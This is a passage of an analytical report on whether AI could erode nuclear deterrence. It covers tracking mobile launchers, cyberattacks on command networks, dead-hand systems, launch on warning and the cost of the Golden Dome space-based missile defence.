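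### Why North Korea is more exposed than Russia or China

North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, roughly an eightieth the size of China, so an attacker that loses track of a launcher there has far less ground to search. Radar aircraft can also look into North Korea from South Korea or from the sea, while most of Russia and China is beyond their reach. North Korea also has fewer roads for launchers to use and fewer lorries for them to blend in with.

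For this reason, Ludvik warns against generalising from the best-known study. In that study, Lieber and Press mapped how well modern sensors could cover North Korea's roads and concluded that the country's launchers were becoming vulnerable, but they acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. The Stanton Foundation proposal objects that they played down gaps in coverage that would help North Korean crews too.

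As with silos, an attacker is much more likely to destroy every mobile launcher if the rival has only a few. Kallenborn argues that AI doesn't have to track launchers all the time, because an attacker could wait for a brief period when it had located every one. If the attacker knows where each launcher is 90 per cent of the time, and the chances are independent, it will know where all the launchers are about 35 per cent of the time for a force of ten, but only 0.5 per cent of the time for a force of 50. The attacker would also have to know that it had located them all, which is difficult if it isn't sure how many launchers the rival has or which are decoys.

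North Korea has tried to make up for its small size by digging tunnels and dispersing its forces. CSIS is studying about 15 to 20 undeclared missile bases, some of which may have been abandoned. One has a hardened drive-through shelter and probably an underground facility. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* argues that the tunnels greatly complicate an attack but don't make it impossible, partly because satellites can monitor the roads that launchers would have to use.

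In a crisis, North Korea would have to either keep its launchers at bases the United States may already know about or send them out onto those roads. Bracken notes that no country has ever dispersed all its mobile missiles, and warns that doing so could provoke the attack that dispersal is meant to help them survive.

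## Could AI silence a rival's warning and command systems?

Submarines and mobile launchers that survive an attack usually need an order before they can retaliate. An attacker that could block the order would not have to find every weapon at once, because it could keep searching while the crews waited. This has become more worrying now that AI systems are very good at finding flaws in software. But blocking an order for a few minutes is much easier than blocking it for good, and the weapons that are hardest to find can also wait the longest for an order.

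### From detection to launch

To retaliate, a country has to detect the attack, assess whether it is real, decide how to respond, transmit an order and carry it out. It can retaliate without early warning, because explosions on its territory would soon reveal the attack. Disabling its warning sensors therefore removes only the option of launching before the warheads land. To prevent retaliation altogether, an attacker has to stop the country from making the decision, transmitting the order or launching its weapons.

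The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of its launch, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track it. Officers compare data from the two kinds of sensor, which rely on different physics, so a fault in one kind alone should not produce a convincing alarm.

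The president can give orders through fixed command posts at the Pentagon and in Nebraska, or through aircraft if an attack destroys those posts. The orders can travel by telephone line, undersea cable, radio or satellite. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) also describes a Cold War backup, a long-range missile that would have broadcast launch codes in flight if leaders had no other way to send them.

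Much of this equipment is old and had its last major upgrade in the 1980s. Its age gives it some protection, since a simple telephone line gives a hacker much less to attack than a modern computer network. But the Pentagon is replacing old equipment with internet-like networks and digital services. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) warns that the change will improve the satellite systems but open more routes for cyberattack. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising nuclear command and control between 2025 and 2034.

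Other parts of a command system are hard to destroy even with perfect intelligence. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani said that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Using AI to locate such a bunker would not help an attacker much. AI might help more against command posts that move by road, or against early warning satellites. Command aircraft are harder to track, because the curvature of the Earth hides them from distant radars.

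Having several ways to send an order makes it much harder to block. Suppose, for illustration, that an order can reach a submarine through four independent channels, and that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all four is only 66 per cent, and with ten channels it would be 35 per cent. By Brodie's reasoning, even the one in three chance that an order gets through with four channels should be more than enough to deter. But if all the channels used the same flawed software, an attacker who found the flaw might be able to block them all. Winter-Levy said that countries guard against this by using different frequencies and different software, and that some systems may not be digital.

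### What delay would be worth

Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, confusing commanders and slowing their reactions. They do not suggest that it could permanently disable a nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy likewise describes a cyberattack as a way to gain time for the rest of a disarming strike.

That time would help an attacker most against the weapons that are already easiest to destroy. A few minutes might be enough to destroy missiles in silos before they could launch. An hour might let the attacker search again for surviving mobile launchers and fire at them a second time. Against submarines, an hour would achieve very little, since the search in Stefanick's example took weeks even with much better sensors. The attacker would also have to keep every channel closed for all that time, while the victim's technicians repaired equipment and set up new links.

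The exception is a country that depends heavily on silos and has few submarines at sea. Such a country could lose most of its arsenal if a short interruption came at the right moment.

### What the discoveries of 2026 show

In 2026, AI developers reported rapid progress in finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted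 testers at first.

AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

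The next findings were more serious. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

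Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Those systems include military command systems, so the advice presumably applies to nuclear command too. NSA (2026) warned that some cryptography is built into hardware and may be difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the equipment. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

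The discoveries show that AI can find weaknesses that experts had missed in mathematics they had relied on for years, so a government can no longer assume that a system is safe just because nobody has broken it yet. The discoveries do not show that AI can break into a nuclear command network, or that any such network uses the weakened cryptography. The joint statement does not mention nuclear systems, and the NSA's announcement names no affected system.

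Breaking a network's cryptography also would not necessarily stop genuine orders from arriving. An attacker that defeats encryption may be able to read messages, and one that defeats digital signatures may be able to forge them. Forged or suspect messages could still cause a delay if crews stopped trusting what they received.

### Obstacles to an attack on nuclear networks

Nuclear weapons are not connected to the internet. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that hackers cannot attack them directly for this reason, and that the weapons and missiles can work with 1950s technology. They consider the systems that transmit launch orders a more plausible weak point. Those systems cannot be completely isolated, because information has to get in and orders have to get out, but they are probably among a country's best protected networks. American law requires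 the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of its nuclear command systems every year.

An attacker would also need to still have access when war began, perhaps years after first getting in. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the defender discovers the access or accidentally closes it with a routine change, the chance that it lasts two years is about 29 per cent. If the plan depends on access to three independent systems, the chance that all three last that long is 2.5 per cent. Better AI might regain lost access quickly, but each attempt would give the defender another chance to notice. Discovery could be very dangerous, since the defender might take the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike. Cortino and Murphy add that the defender might also blame the wrong country.

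The attacker also cannot rehearse its plan on the real network without risking the war it is preparing for, so it has to practise on a model. Winter-Levy said that such a model can be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the network, whose details are secret. AI could build a better model from the same information, but it could not supply details the attacker had never obtained, such as a backup radio that the defender had never switched on. As with untested missiles, a leader would have to risk the country's cities on a plan never tried on the real network.

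Defenders can use AI too. The companies said in their August letter that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their appeal to use this "defenders' window". A defender can also examine its own code and equipment, while an attacker has to work from stolen or incomplete information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed country to conduct new safety reviews that take AI into account.

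This advantage could disappear if one country's AI were far ahead of its rival's. The leader might find flaws that the rival's AI could not, and find them faster than the rival could replace its equipment. The rival would still have some crude defences, such as disconnecting vulnerable systems, returning to older radios and telephone lines, or giving its commanders instructions in advance.

### Retaliation without leaders

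American planners describe their basic requirement as "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and must never be able to launch without one. The two aims conflict, because the more strictly a country requires a central order, the more an attacker gains by blocking it. Giving other people launch authority in advance reduces that gain but makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

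Britain deals with this problem through letters of last resort. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter's contents are secret, but it may order retaliation. The commander needs no further message, so an attacker that destroyed every transmitter in Britain still could not be sure of preventing retaliation.

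The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, also called the "Dead Hand". Accounts differ on how it worked. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that it would launch missiles automatically. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that would watch for a nuclear attack, try to contact the leadership and, if it could not, pass launch authority to a lower-ranking official. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Michael Horowitz, 2026) adds that, by most accounts, Perimeter would also have fired rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

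If Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, works as Schwartz and Horowitz describe, silencing Russia's leaders during a nuclear attack would help to trigger retaliation. To prevent that, an attacker would also have to disable Perimeter without knowing exactly how it works. Such a system can also give false alarms. RAND examined three routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia, and one began with Perimeter falsely indicating an attack.

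Goldstein and Salib expect that countries afraid of AI might spread launch authority more widely or build dead hands of their own. One version would launch unless somebody sent a coded signal at regular intervals. Such a system would be very hard to silence, but a broken transmitter or a cyberattack on the signal could start a nuclear war.

Automation might also make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A survey about an imaginary crisis is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it suggests that a country falling behind in AI could gain bargaining power from a dangerous automated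 system that requires little advanced technology.

### Launch on warning

A country can also fire before an attack arrives, so that it doesn't have to send orders afterward. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. One fired from a nearby submarine takes less time, and Li assumed 14 minutes for American submarine missiles aimed at China. The table uses these flight times, with invented figures for the steps in between.

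| | Land-based missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Radars confirm it and officers assess it | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time left for the leader to decide | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

A cyberattack that delayed the defender by three minutes would leave 12 minutes for a decision in the first case and none in the second. A short delay could do the most damage in the second case, but it would not matter to a submarine crew under orders to wait.

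Launch on warning can ruin even an excellent disarming strike. Suppose an attack on 400 silos, each holding one missile, would leave four missiles on average if the defender waited. If there is a one in five chance that the defender launches before the warheads arrive, it would have about 83 missiles on average for retaliation. Better accuracy cannot remove that risk, so the attacker must be confident that its rival will fail to see the attack, fail to believe it, or fail to act in time.

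The drawback is a greater risk of war by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet early warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. The Soviet arsenal was especially exposed to such errors because thousands of its warheads were on alert and ready for use at short notice (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

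Even a very reliable warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 10,000 each year, and the chance of a convincing false alarm is one in 1,000. Ten out of 11 convincing alarms would then be false. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely, so leaders have better reason to believe an alarm, and a false one is more likely to lead to a launch.

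AI could make warning systems better or worse. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. If it cut the assessment time for the land-based missile attack in the table from eight minutes to three, the leader would have 20 minutes to decide instead of 15. But Horowitz points out that there are no records of real nuclear attacks for an AI to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulations. An officer in Petrov's position might also trust the AI too much to question it.

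A country will probably accept more risk if it thinks its nuclear weapons are vulnerable. Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second strike have less reason to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems. A country with secure submarines can wait until explosions confirm an attack. A country that expects AI to expose its submarines and launchers has more reason to adopt launch on warning, or even to strike first. China is already building the sensors for launch on warning.

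## Could AI make missile defence work against a large arsenal?

Missiles that survive a first strike and receive an order to launch still have to get past the other side's defences. No existing defence could stop a large nuclear attack, but the United States is planning a much more ambitious one, called Golden Dome. AI could help such a system react faster, tell warheads from decoys and use better interceptors. The defender's cost disadvantage is harder to overcome, because each missile an attacker adds can force the defender to put hundreds more interceptors into orbit.

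### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

In the boost phase, which lasts roughly three to five minutes, a long-range missile's engines carry it into space. Satellites can easily detect the hot exhaust, and the warheads are still attached, so a single hit can stop them all. But it is difficult to get an interceptor to the missile in time.

In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. This gives the defender more time, but decoys also work best in this phase. Space has no air to slow a balloon down, so one weighing less than a kilogram follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms. A missile can release many balloons along with its warheads. The attacker can also put each warhead inside a balloon, so that the defender can't find it by looking for the object that seems different.

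In the terminal phase, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, and the air slows the decoy balloons or burns them up. But an interceptor then has only a minute or so to act and can protect only the area around it. The attacker can choose a few cities and send more warheads than the interceptors there can handle.

Combining the phases helps a great deal. Suppose a defence has three layers that each stop 70 per cent of the warheads reaching them. If the layers fail independently, only 27 of 1,000 warheads get through on average, and only about two in five attacks with 20 warheads would get any through. But the layers may share sensors and software, so one fault could weaken all of them. And even 27 warheads are within the range that Glaser thinks could destroy a society.

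### The cost of stopping one more missile

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. In 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, said the United States should deploy a missile defence only if the defence could survive an attack and was cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to it was cheaper than adding enough missiles to overcome it. If adding to the defence costs more, the attacker can always restore its position for less than the defender has just spent.

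Nitze's test compares the cost of one more missile with the cost of countering it, so a defence can pass even if its total cost is very high. A defence that fails the test can still work if the defender is rich enough to keep outspending its rival. A three-to-one cost disadvantage matters less to a country with ten times its rival's resources, which is one reason an economic lead from AI could affect missile defence.

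### Interceptors in orbit

Boost-phase defence avoids most of the decoy problem, but many Russian and Chinese missiles are too far inland for interceptors based on ships or in neighbouring countries to reach in time. The alternative is to put the interceptors in space. Reagan's missile defence programme produced a design called Brilliant Pebbles, in which thousands of small satellites with their own sensors would ram rising missiles. The US government cancelled it in 1993.

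Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth and can't stay above a missile field, so most of them are out of range when the missiles launch. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors in orbit divided by the number close enough to reach a missile at any given moment.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calculated how many interceptors various threats would require. They used a model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two supporters of Brilliant Pebbles, had published in 1990. It depends mainly on three quantities:

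- burn time, which is how long the missile's engines run
- release time, which is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure
- the speed of the interceptor

An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time it has to fly, which is the target missile's burn time minus the release time. Russia's Topol burns for 186 seconds, so a release time of 45 seconds leaves the interceptor 141 seconds. At 4 kilometres a second, it can reach a missile up to 564 kilometres away. Cutting the release time to 15 seconds extends the reach to 684 kilometres.

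The number of satellites needed falls with the square of the interceptor's reach, because each satellite covers a circle with that radius. In effect, the model divides the area of the band of Earth the satellites fly over by the area of that circle. For missiles launched from a single point, this gives 4 × sin(L) × (R/r)² satellites per missile, where L is the highest latitude the defence covers, R is the Earth's radius and r is the interceptor's reach. At the latitude of China's northernmost silo field, the defender would need about 345 satellites per missile with the 45-second release and 235 with the 15-second release, so deciding 30 seconds faster cuts the constellation by about a third.

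The defender needs slightly fewer satellites if the missiles come from a wide field, because more satellites are within reach of some part of the field. If the missiles launch together, the number of satellites needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles. The table gives Lair and colleagues' results for interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second, with costs for a 30-second release.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors with a 45-second release | With 30 seconds | With 15 seconds | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
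|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean, 100-second burn | 9,141 | 5,646 | 3,830 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 Chinese, 190-second burn | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 34 Russian, 245-second burn | 2,906 | 2,646 | 2,420 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation today, has about 10,500 satellites. The 110 Chinese missiles would come from only one of China's three large silo fields. Lair and colleagues included the hypothetical North Korean missile to show how much a short burn time matters.

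The estimate for the Russian case is low because the model gives the interceptors another 100 seconds after the engines stop, while the missile releases its warheads. Most of the warheads would already be on their way by then. If the interceptors had to hit the missiles before the engines stopped, the same formula gives about 5,500 satellites with a 30-second release. Even an early hit might destroy only the rocket and leave a warhead to fall short of its target, possibly on an allied country.

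Canavan and Teller reached a much more favourable answer because they assumed that interceptors would have about 600 seconds to stop a heavy Soviet missile. Lair and colleagues found that they would have under 360 seconds, even including the time to release most of the warheads. The shorter time roughly triples the number of satellites needed, given a 30-second release and the 6-kilometre-a-second interceptors Canavan and Teller assumed.

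The newer estimates also favour the defender by assuming that every interceptor reaches full speed instantly and never misses. Sending two interceptors at each missile would double the size of the constellation needed. The satellites would last only about five years in such low orbits, so the defender would have to replace about a fifth of them every year.

### Does the defence pass Nitze's test?

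In the Chinese case with a 30-second release, the United States needs about 250 satellites to defend against each missile. If China added one more missile, the United States would have to spend about $1.1 billion to restore its coverage, plus about $210 million a year to replace satellites. If the extra missile and its silo cost China $100 million, the United States would be spending about $11 for every dollar China spent, before paying for any replacements.

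The real ratio would probably be worse, because Lair and colleagues deliberately assumed a very low price of $1.3 million per interceptor, not counting launch. The SM-3 Block IIA, an American ship-launched interceptor, costs nearly $30 million. However, they also used today's commercial launch price of about $4,200 a kilogram. If that fell to $500 a kilogram and interceptors really did cost $1.3 million, stopping the extra missile would cost about $410 million. To break even at $100 million, each armed satellite would have to cost about $400,000 including launch, less than a third of the price they assumed for the interceptor alone.

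Highly automated factories might eventually reach that price, but they could also make missiles cheaper. An attacker could also use up interceptors by launching cheap, unarmed rockets whose exhaust looked like a real missile's. The faster the defence had to decide, the easier it would be to fool.

Missiles can also be built to burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were about 5 per cent heavier. If all 110 missiles in the Chinese field burned out this quickly, the number of interceptors needed with a 30-second release would rise from about 27,000 to 130,000. One report to an American review in the 1980s put the shortest feasible burn time at 60 seconds, with a payload loss of under 20 per cent.

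Attacking the satellites might be even cheaper. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Lair and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study. But an attacker would only have to open a gap in the constellation over its missile fields for a few minutes.

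### How much time could AI save?

AI could shorten the release time only if the delay came from analysing data or making decisions. The American Physical Society's 2003 study of boost-phase defence, which Lair and colleagues used for their 45-second case, assumed that cloud would hide a missile until it had climbed 7 kilometres. A solid-fuel missile would take about 30 seconds to reach that height, and working out where it was heading would take another 15.

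Software could shorten the 15-second delay before release, but it can't make the missile climb faster. In the Topol example, removing the delay entirely would extend the interceptor's reach from 564 to 624 kilometres and reduce the constellation by 18 per cent. Getting the delay down to 15 seconds would also require sensors that could detect the missile earlier, which AI might help to design. Even with no delay, covering the one Chinese silo field would take almost 20,000 interceptors.

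A faster decision helps more against a missile that burns quickly. For the hypothetical North Korean missile, cutting the release time from 45 to 15 seconds reduces the required constellation by 58 per cent, because the 30 seconds saved are a large part of the missile's 100-second burn. An adversary would build fast-burning missiles to beat the defence, so automating the decision is especially tempting against them.

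But a 15-second release leaves almost no time for a person to decide. The system might fire at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. That is less dangerous than launching nuclear weapons by mistake, but shooting down a Russian or Chinese rocket in a crisis could still start a war.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome began in January 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order for a shield against a wide range of missiles, with some interceptors based in space. The Pentagon plans to connect existing and new sensors and weapons through a shared command system, but it hasn't published the full design. It aims to have a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and to finish in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

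Golden Dome's early tests have concentrated on software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the first two large tests checked the command system and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). One took place in June at White Sands, New Mexico. Officials called the results promising but released few details, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the system would handle a real attack.

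Work on the interceptors is at an earlier stage. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts together worth up to $3.2 billion for space-based interceptors and wants to demonstrate a capability by 2028. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests by August (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). The ground-based Next Generation Interceptor, which is meant to hit warheads in midcourse, has passed two tests after motor problems delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*).

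The Pentagon puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion, which covers ten years of deployment, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates about $1.2 trillion for 20 years of development, deployment and operation.

The designs may differ as well. The CBO analysts had no detailed plan to work from, so they priced their own design for a system that would meet the aims of the executive order. They suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a smaller system, or expecting other parts of the defence budget to pay for some of it.

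Space-based interceptors account for most of the larger figure. The budget office assumes 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million each, according to the defence news site TWZ in *7,800 Interceptors In Space* (2026). The first set would cost about $170 billion, nearly as much as the Pentagon's estimate for all of Golden Dome. Replacing almost 1,600 satellites a year would cost another $35 billion annually. Cheaper rockets would save little, because the estimate already assumes a launch price of $500 a kilogram, and launch is less than 5 per cent of this layer's cost at that price.

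For that money, the space-based layer could engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. The budget office says the whole system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Even this may be optimistic, because Lair and colleagues infer that the calculation assumed a release time of about 15 seconds. Against a missile that burned for three minutes, a release time of 45 seconds would require about 50% more satellites.

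Congress hasn't settled how to pay for the programme. It provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon's request for 2027 depends mostly on a separate one-off spending bill. In November, the senators who oversee defence spending proposed adding $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead, and asked for an independent cost estimate.

### Finding the warheads among the decoys

Faster release helps only in the boost phase. In midcourse, AI would mainly help by telling warheads from decoys, which could greatly reduce the number of interceptors needed. Suppose 20 warheads arrive with 200 balloons. A defence that can't tell them apart has to fire interceptors at all 220 objects. A defence whose software recognises 95 per cent of the warheads and mistakes only 5 per cent of the balloons for warheads would, on average, fire at 29 objects and ignore one warhead.

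A heavy warhead holds its heat longer than an empty balloon and may wobble differently as it spins. AI could help tell the two apart by combining small clues from radar and infrared sensors that engineers would struggle to use by hand.

But the attacker controls what the software learns from. It can test its decoys in a vacuum chamber, where foreign radars can't see them, and fly different ones in its public missile tests. It can put small heaters in the balloons, vary the weight inside them, or disguise the warheads differently on each missile. If an unfamiliar disguise cut the share of warheads the software recognised from 95 to 50 per cent, the defence wouldn't fire at ten of the 20 warheads.

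A country far ahead in AI could simulate thousands of possible disguises and train its software on all of them. That would help most against a rival with crude decoys. But the country couldn't confirm before an attack that the real decoys resembled the simulated ones, and if its software misclassified one warhead, it would probably misclassify every warhead with the same disguise. Better software could not distinguish two objects that gave off exactly the same signals, so the defender would need a new kind of sensor or would have to shoot at both.

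### Using interceptors better

Battle management means deciding which interceptor should go after which target. AI could make a clear difference here, because the defender controls more of the problem. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, and the defender wants a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 warheads. Firing two at every warhead takes 40 interceptors. If the system instead fires one at each, checks which missed, and fires a second only at the remaining warheads, it needs 22 on average.

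Firing a second interceptor only if the first misses requires time for another shot and a reliable way to see whether the first one worked. Midcourse defence may have both, but boost-phase defence usually has neither. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has called its command system the programme's "secret sauce". Such a system can get more out of a limited number of interceptors, but it can't make up for having too few within reach.

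AI could also improve the interceptors, which face a trade-off between speed and weight. In the Chinese case with a 30-second release, raising the speed from 4 to 8 kilometres a second cuts the constellation from 27,319 to 7,094 satellites. But the faster interceptor needs so much fuel that each satellite weighs 5.4 tonnes instead of 0.7, and the initial cost rises from $118 billion to $171 billion. At 6 kilometres a second, the initial cost is $112 billion, the lowest of the three. However, the calculation unrealistically uses the same price before launch for all three interceptors.

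Making the part that hits the missile lighter would save much more weight across the whole satellite. That part weighs about 95 kilograms with its fuel, and almost everything else on the satellite exists to carry or protect it. If the rest scales in proportion, cutting one kilogram from it saves about 7.5 kilograms in orbit for an interceptor with a speed of 4 kilometres a second, and 57 kilograms for one with a speed of 8. AI might make such savings possible by finding better materials, sensors and engines, but progress would have to be substantial. The American Physical Society's 2003 study considered speeds much above 5 kilometres a second highly aspirational, and its 2025 study made similar judgements, according to Lair and colleagues.

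### The case for an imperfect defence

One argument for missile defence is that it would protect the country from a small attack by North Korea, or from a few missiles launched by accident, even if it couldn't stop everything Russia or China might launch. Saving even one city would be enormously valuable. But North Korea could respond by building more missiles, and once it could launch 20 at once from the same area instead of ten, the space-based layer in the budget office's design would have to double in size. Ground-based interceptors would be a much cheaper way to meet this threat, as TWZ points out, although they can't stop missiles in the boost phase.

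A second argument is that a defence complicates an attacker's plans. Suppose a country wants to destroy five military bases with one warhead each, and the defence stops half of all warheads. The chance that all five get through is about 3 per cent. The attacker would have to send many more, and might decide that such a large attack was too dangerous. This is a good reason to think a defence would help against limited strikes on particular targets. The argument is much weaker for retaliation, because a country that wants to punish its attacker doesn't need any particular warhead to arrive. If it launched 200 at cities, the same defence would let through about 100.

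The argument most relevant to the nuclear revolution is that a defence could stop the missiles that survived a disarming strike. The number of satellites needed depends on how many missiles are launched together, so a first strike would make the task much easier. If it left ten missiles in the Chinese silo field, stopping them would take about 2,500 interceptors at a 30-second release, or 5,000 with two shots at each missile. At Lair and colleagues' low prices, these would cost $11–22 billion. A country might therefore be able to afford a defence against the surviving missiles, even if that defence would be hopeless against the whole arsenal.

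The weapons that survived the strike might still be hard to intercept, however. They would probably include the submarines and mobile launchers that the attacker had failed to find, and a submarine can launch a dozen or more missiles from almost the same place. Warheads that got past the space-based layer would reach midcourse with their decoys. The attacker would also need the strike and the defence to work together the first time.

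Other countries can build space-based interceptors too. In October 2026, China reportedly fired a weapon from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). It isn't clear whether the test succeeded.

A rival also can't easily tell which missiles a constellation is meant to stop. The 5,646 interceptors in the North Korean example could engage only four missiles that burned for 100 seconds. But the same satellites would pass over China, where they could engage about 22 missiles from a single silo field if those missiles burned for 190 seconds.

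## How have Russia and China answered American missile defence and counterforce?

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002. The United States has since deployed a few dozen interceptors, mainly to defend against North Korea. They could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, but American missiles were becoming more accurate over the same period, and Russia and China had to plan for whatever the United States might build next. Their response shows how quickly a nuclear power adapts when it thinks its ability to retaliate may be at risk.

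### Russia's new weapons

On 1 March 2018 President Putin showed Russia's parliament videos of several new nuclear weapons. According to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, he said that Russia's response to American missile defence, "apart from protests and warnings", had been to work on new weapons ever since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Four of the weapons are designed to get past the defences in different ways.

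Avangard is a glide vehicle that a rocket lifts towards space. It then flies through the upper atmosphere at several times the speed of sound, changing course as it goes. Midcourse interceptors are poorly suited to stopping it because they rely on their target following a predictable path.

Sarmat is a very large missile that can probably carry up to ten warheads along with decoys. Its range should let it fly over the South Pole as well as the North. American early warning radars face mainly north, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons In Space*, so an attack from the south might avoid them.

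Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be intercepted* (2018) quotes Putin describing it as a low-flying missile that has an almost unlimited range, follows an unpredictable path and could fly around defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean underwater, where missile defences can't reach it.

Only Burevestnik and Poseidon would also avoid interceptors in orbit. Avangard and Sarmat launch on large rockets, which a space-based defence could try to hit during the boost phase. Russia is also developing Yars-M, a missile whose warheads would each have their own engine and separate earlier in flight, giving the defender less time to stop them all with one hit.

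### What Russia has fielded so far

Avangard entered service in 2019, but *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists only 12 Avangards. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has deployed about 1,800 strategic warheads, so Avangard makes up less than 1 per cent of them.

Russia originally planned to introduce its Sarmat ICBM in 2018. The missile first flew successfully in April 2022. A test in February 2023 probably failed, one in September 2024 wrecked its launch silo, and another failed in November 2025. Its second successful test was on 12 May 2026, and the commander of Russia's missile forces then told Putin that the first regiment would be in place by the end of the year, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026).

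Russia may already have loaded a Sarmat missile into a silo. An International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis of satellite images found loading equipment around a Siberian silo in June, according to Shoaib (2026), *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*. Even so, two known successes in at least five attempts give little reason to think the missile is reliable. Its predecessor, the Voevoda, had 20 successful tests before deployment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*.

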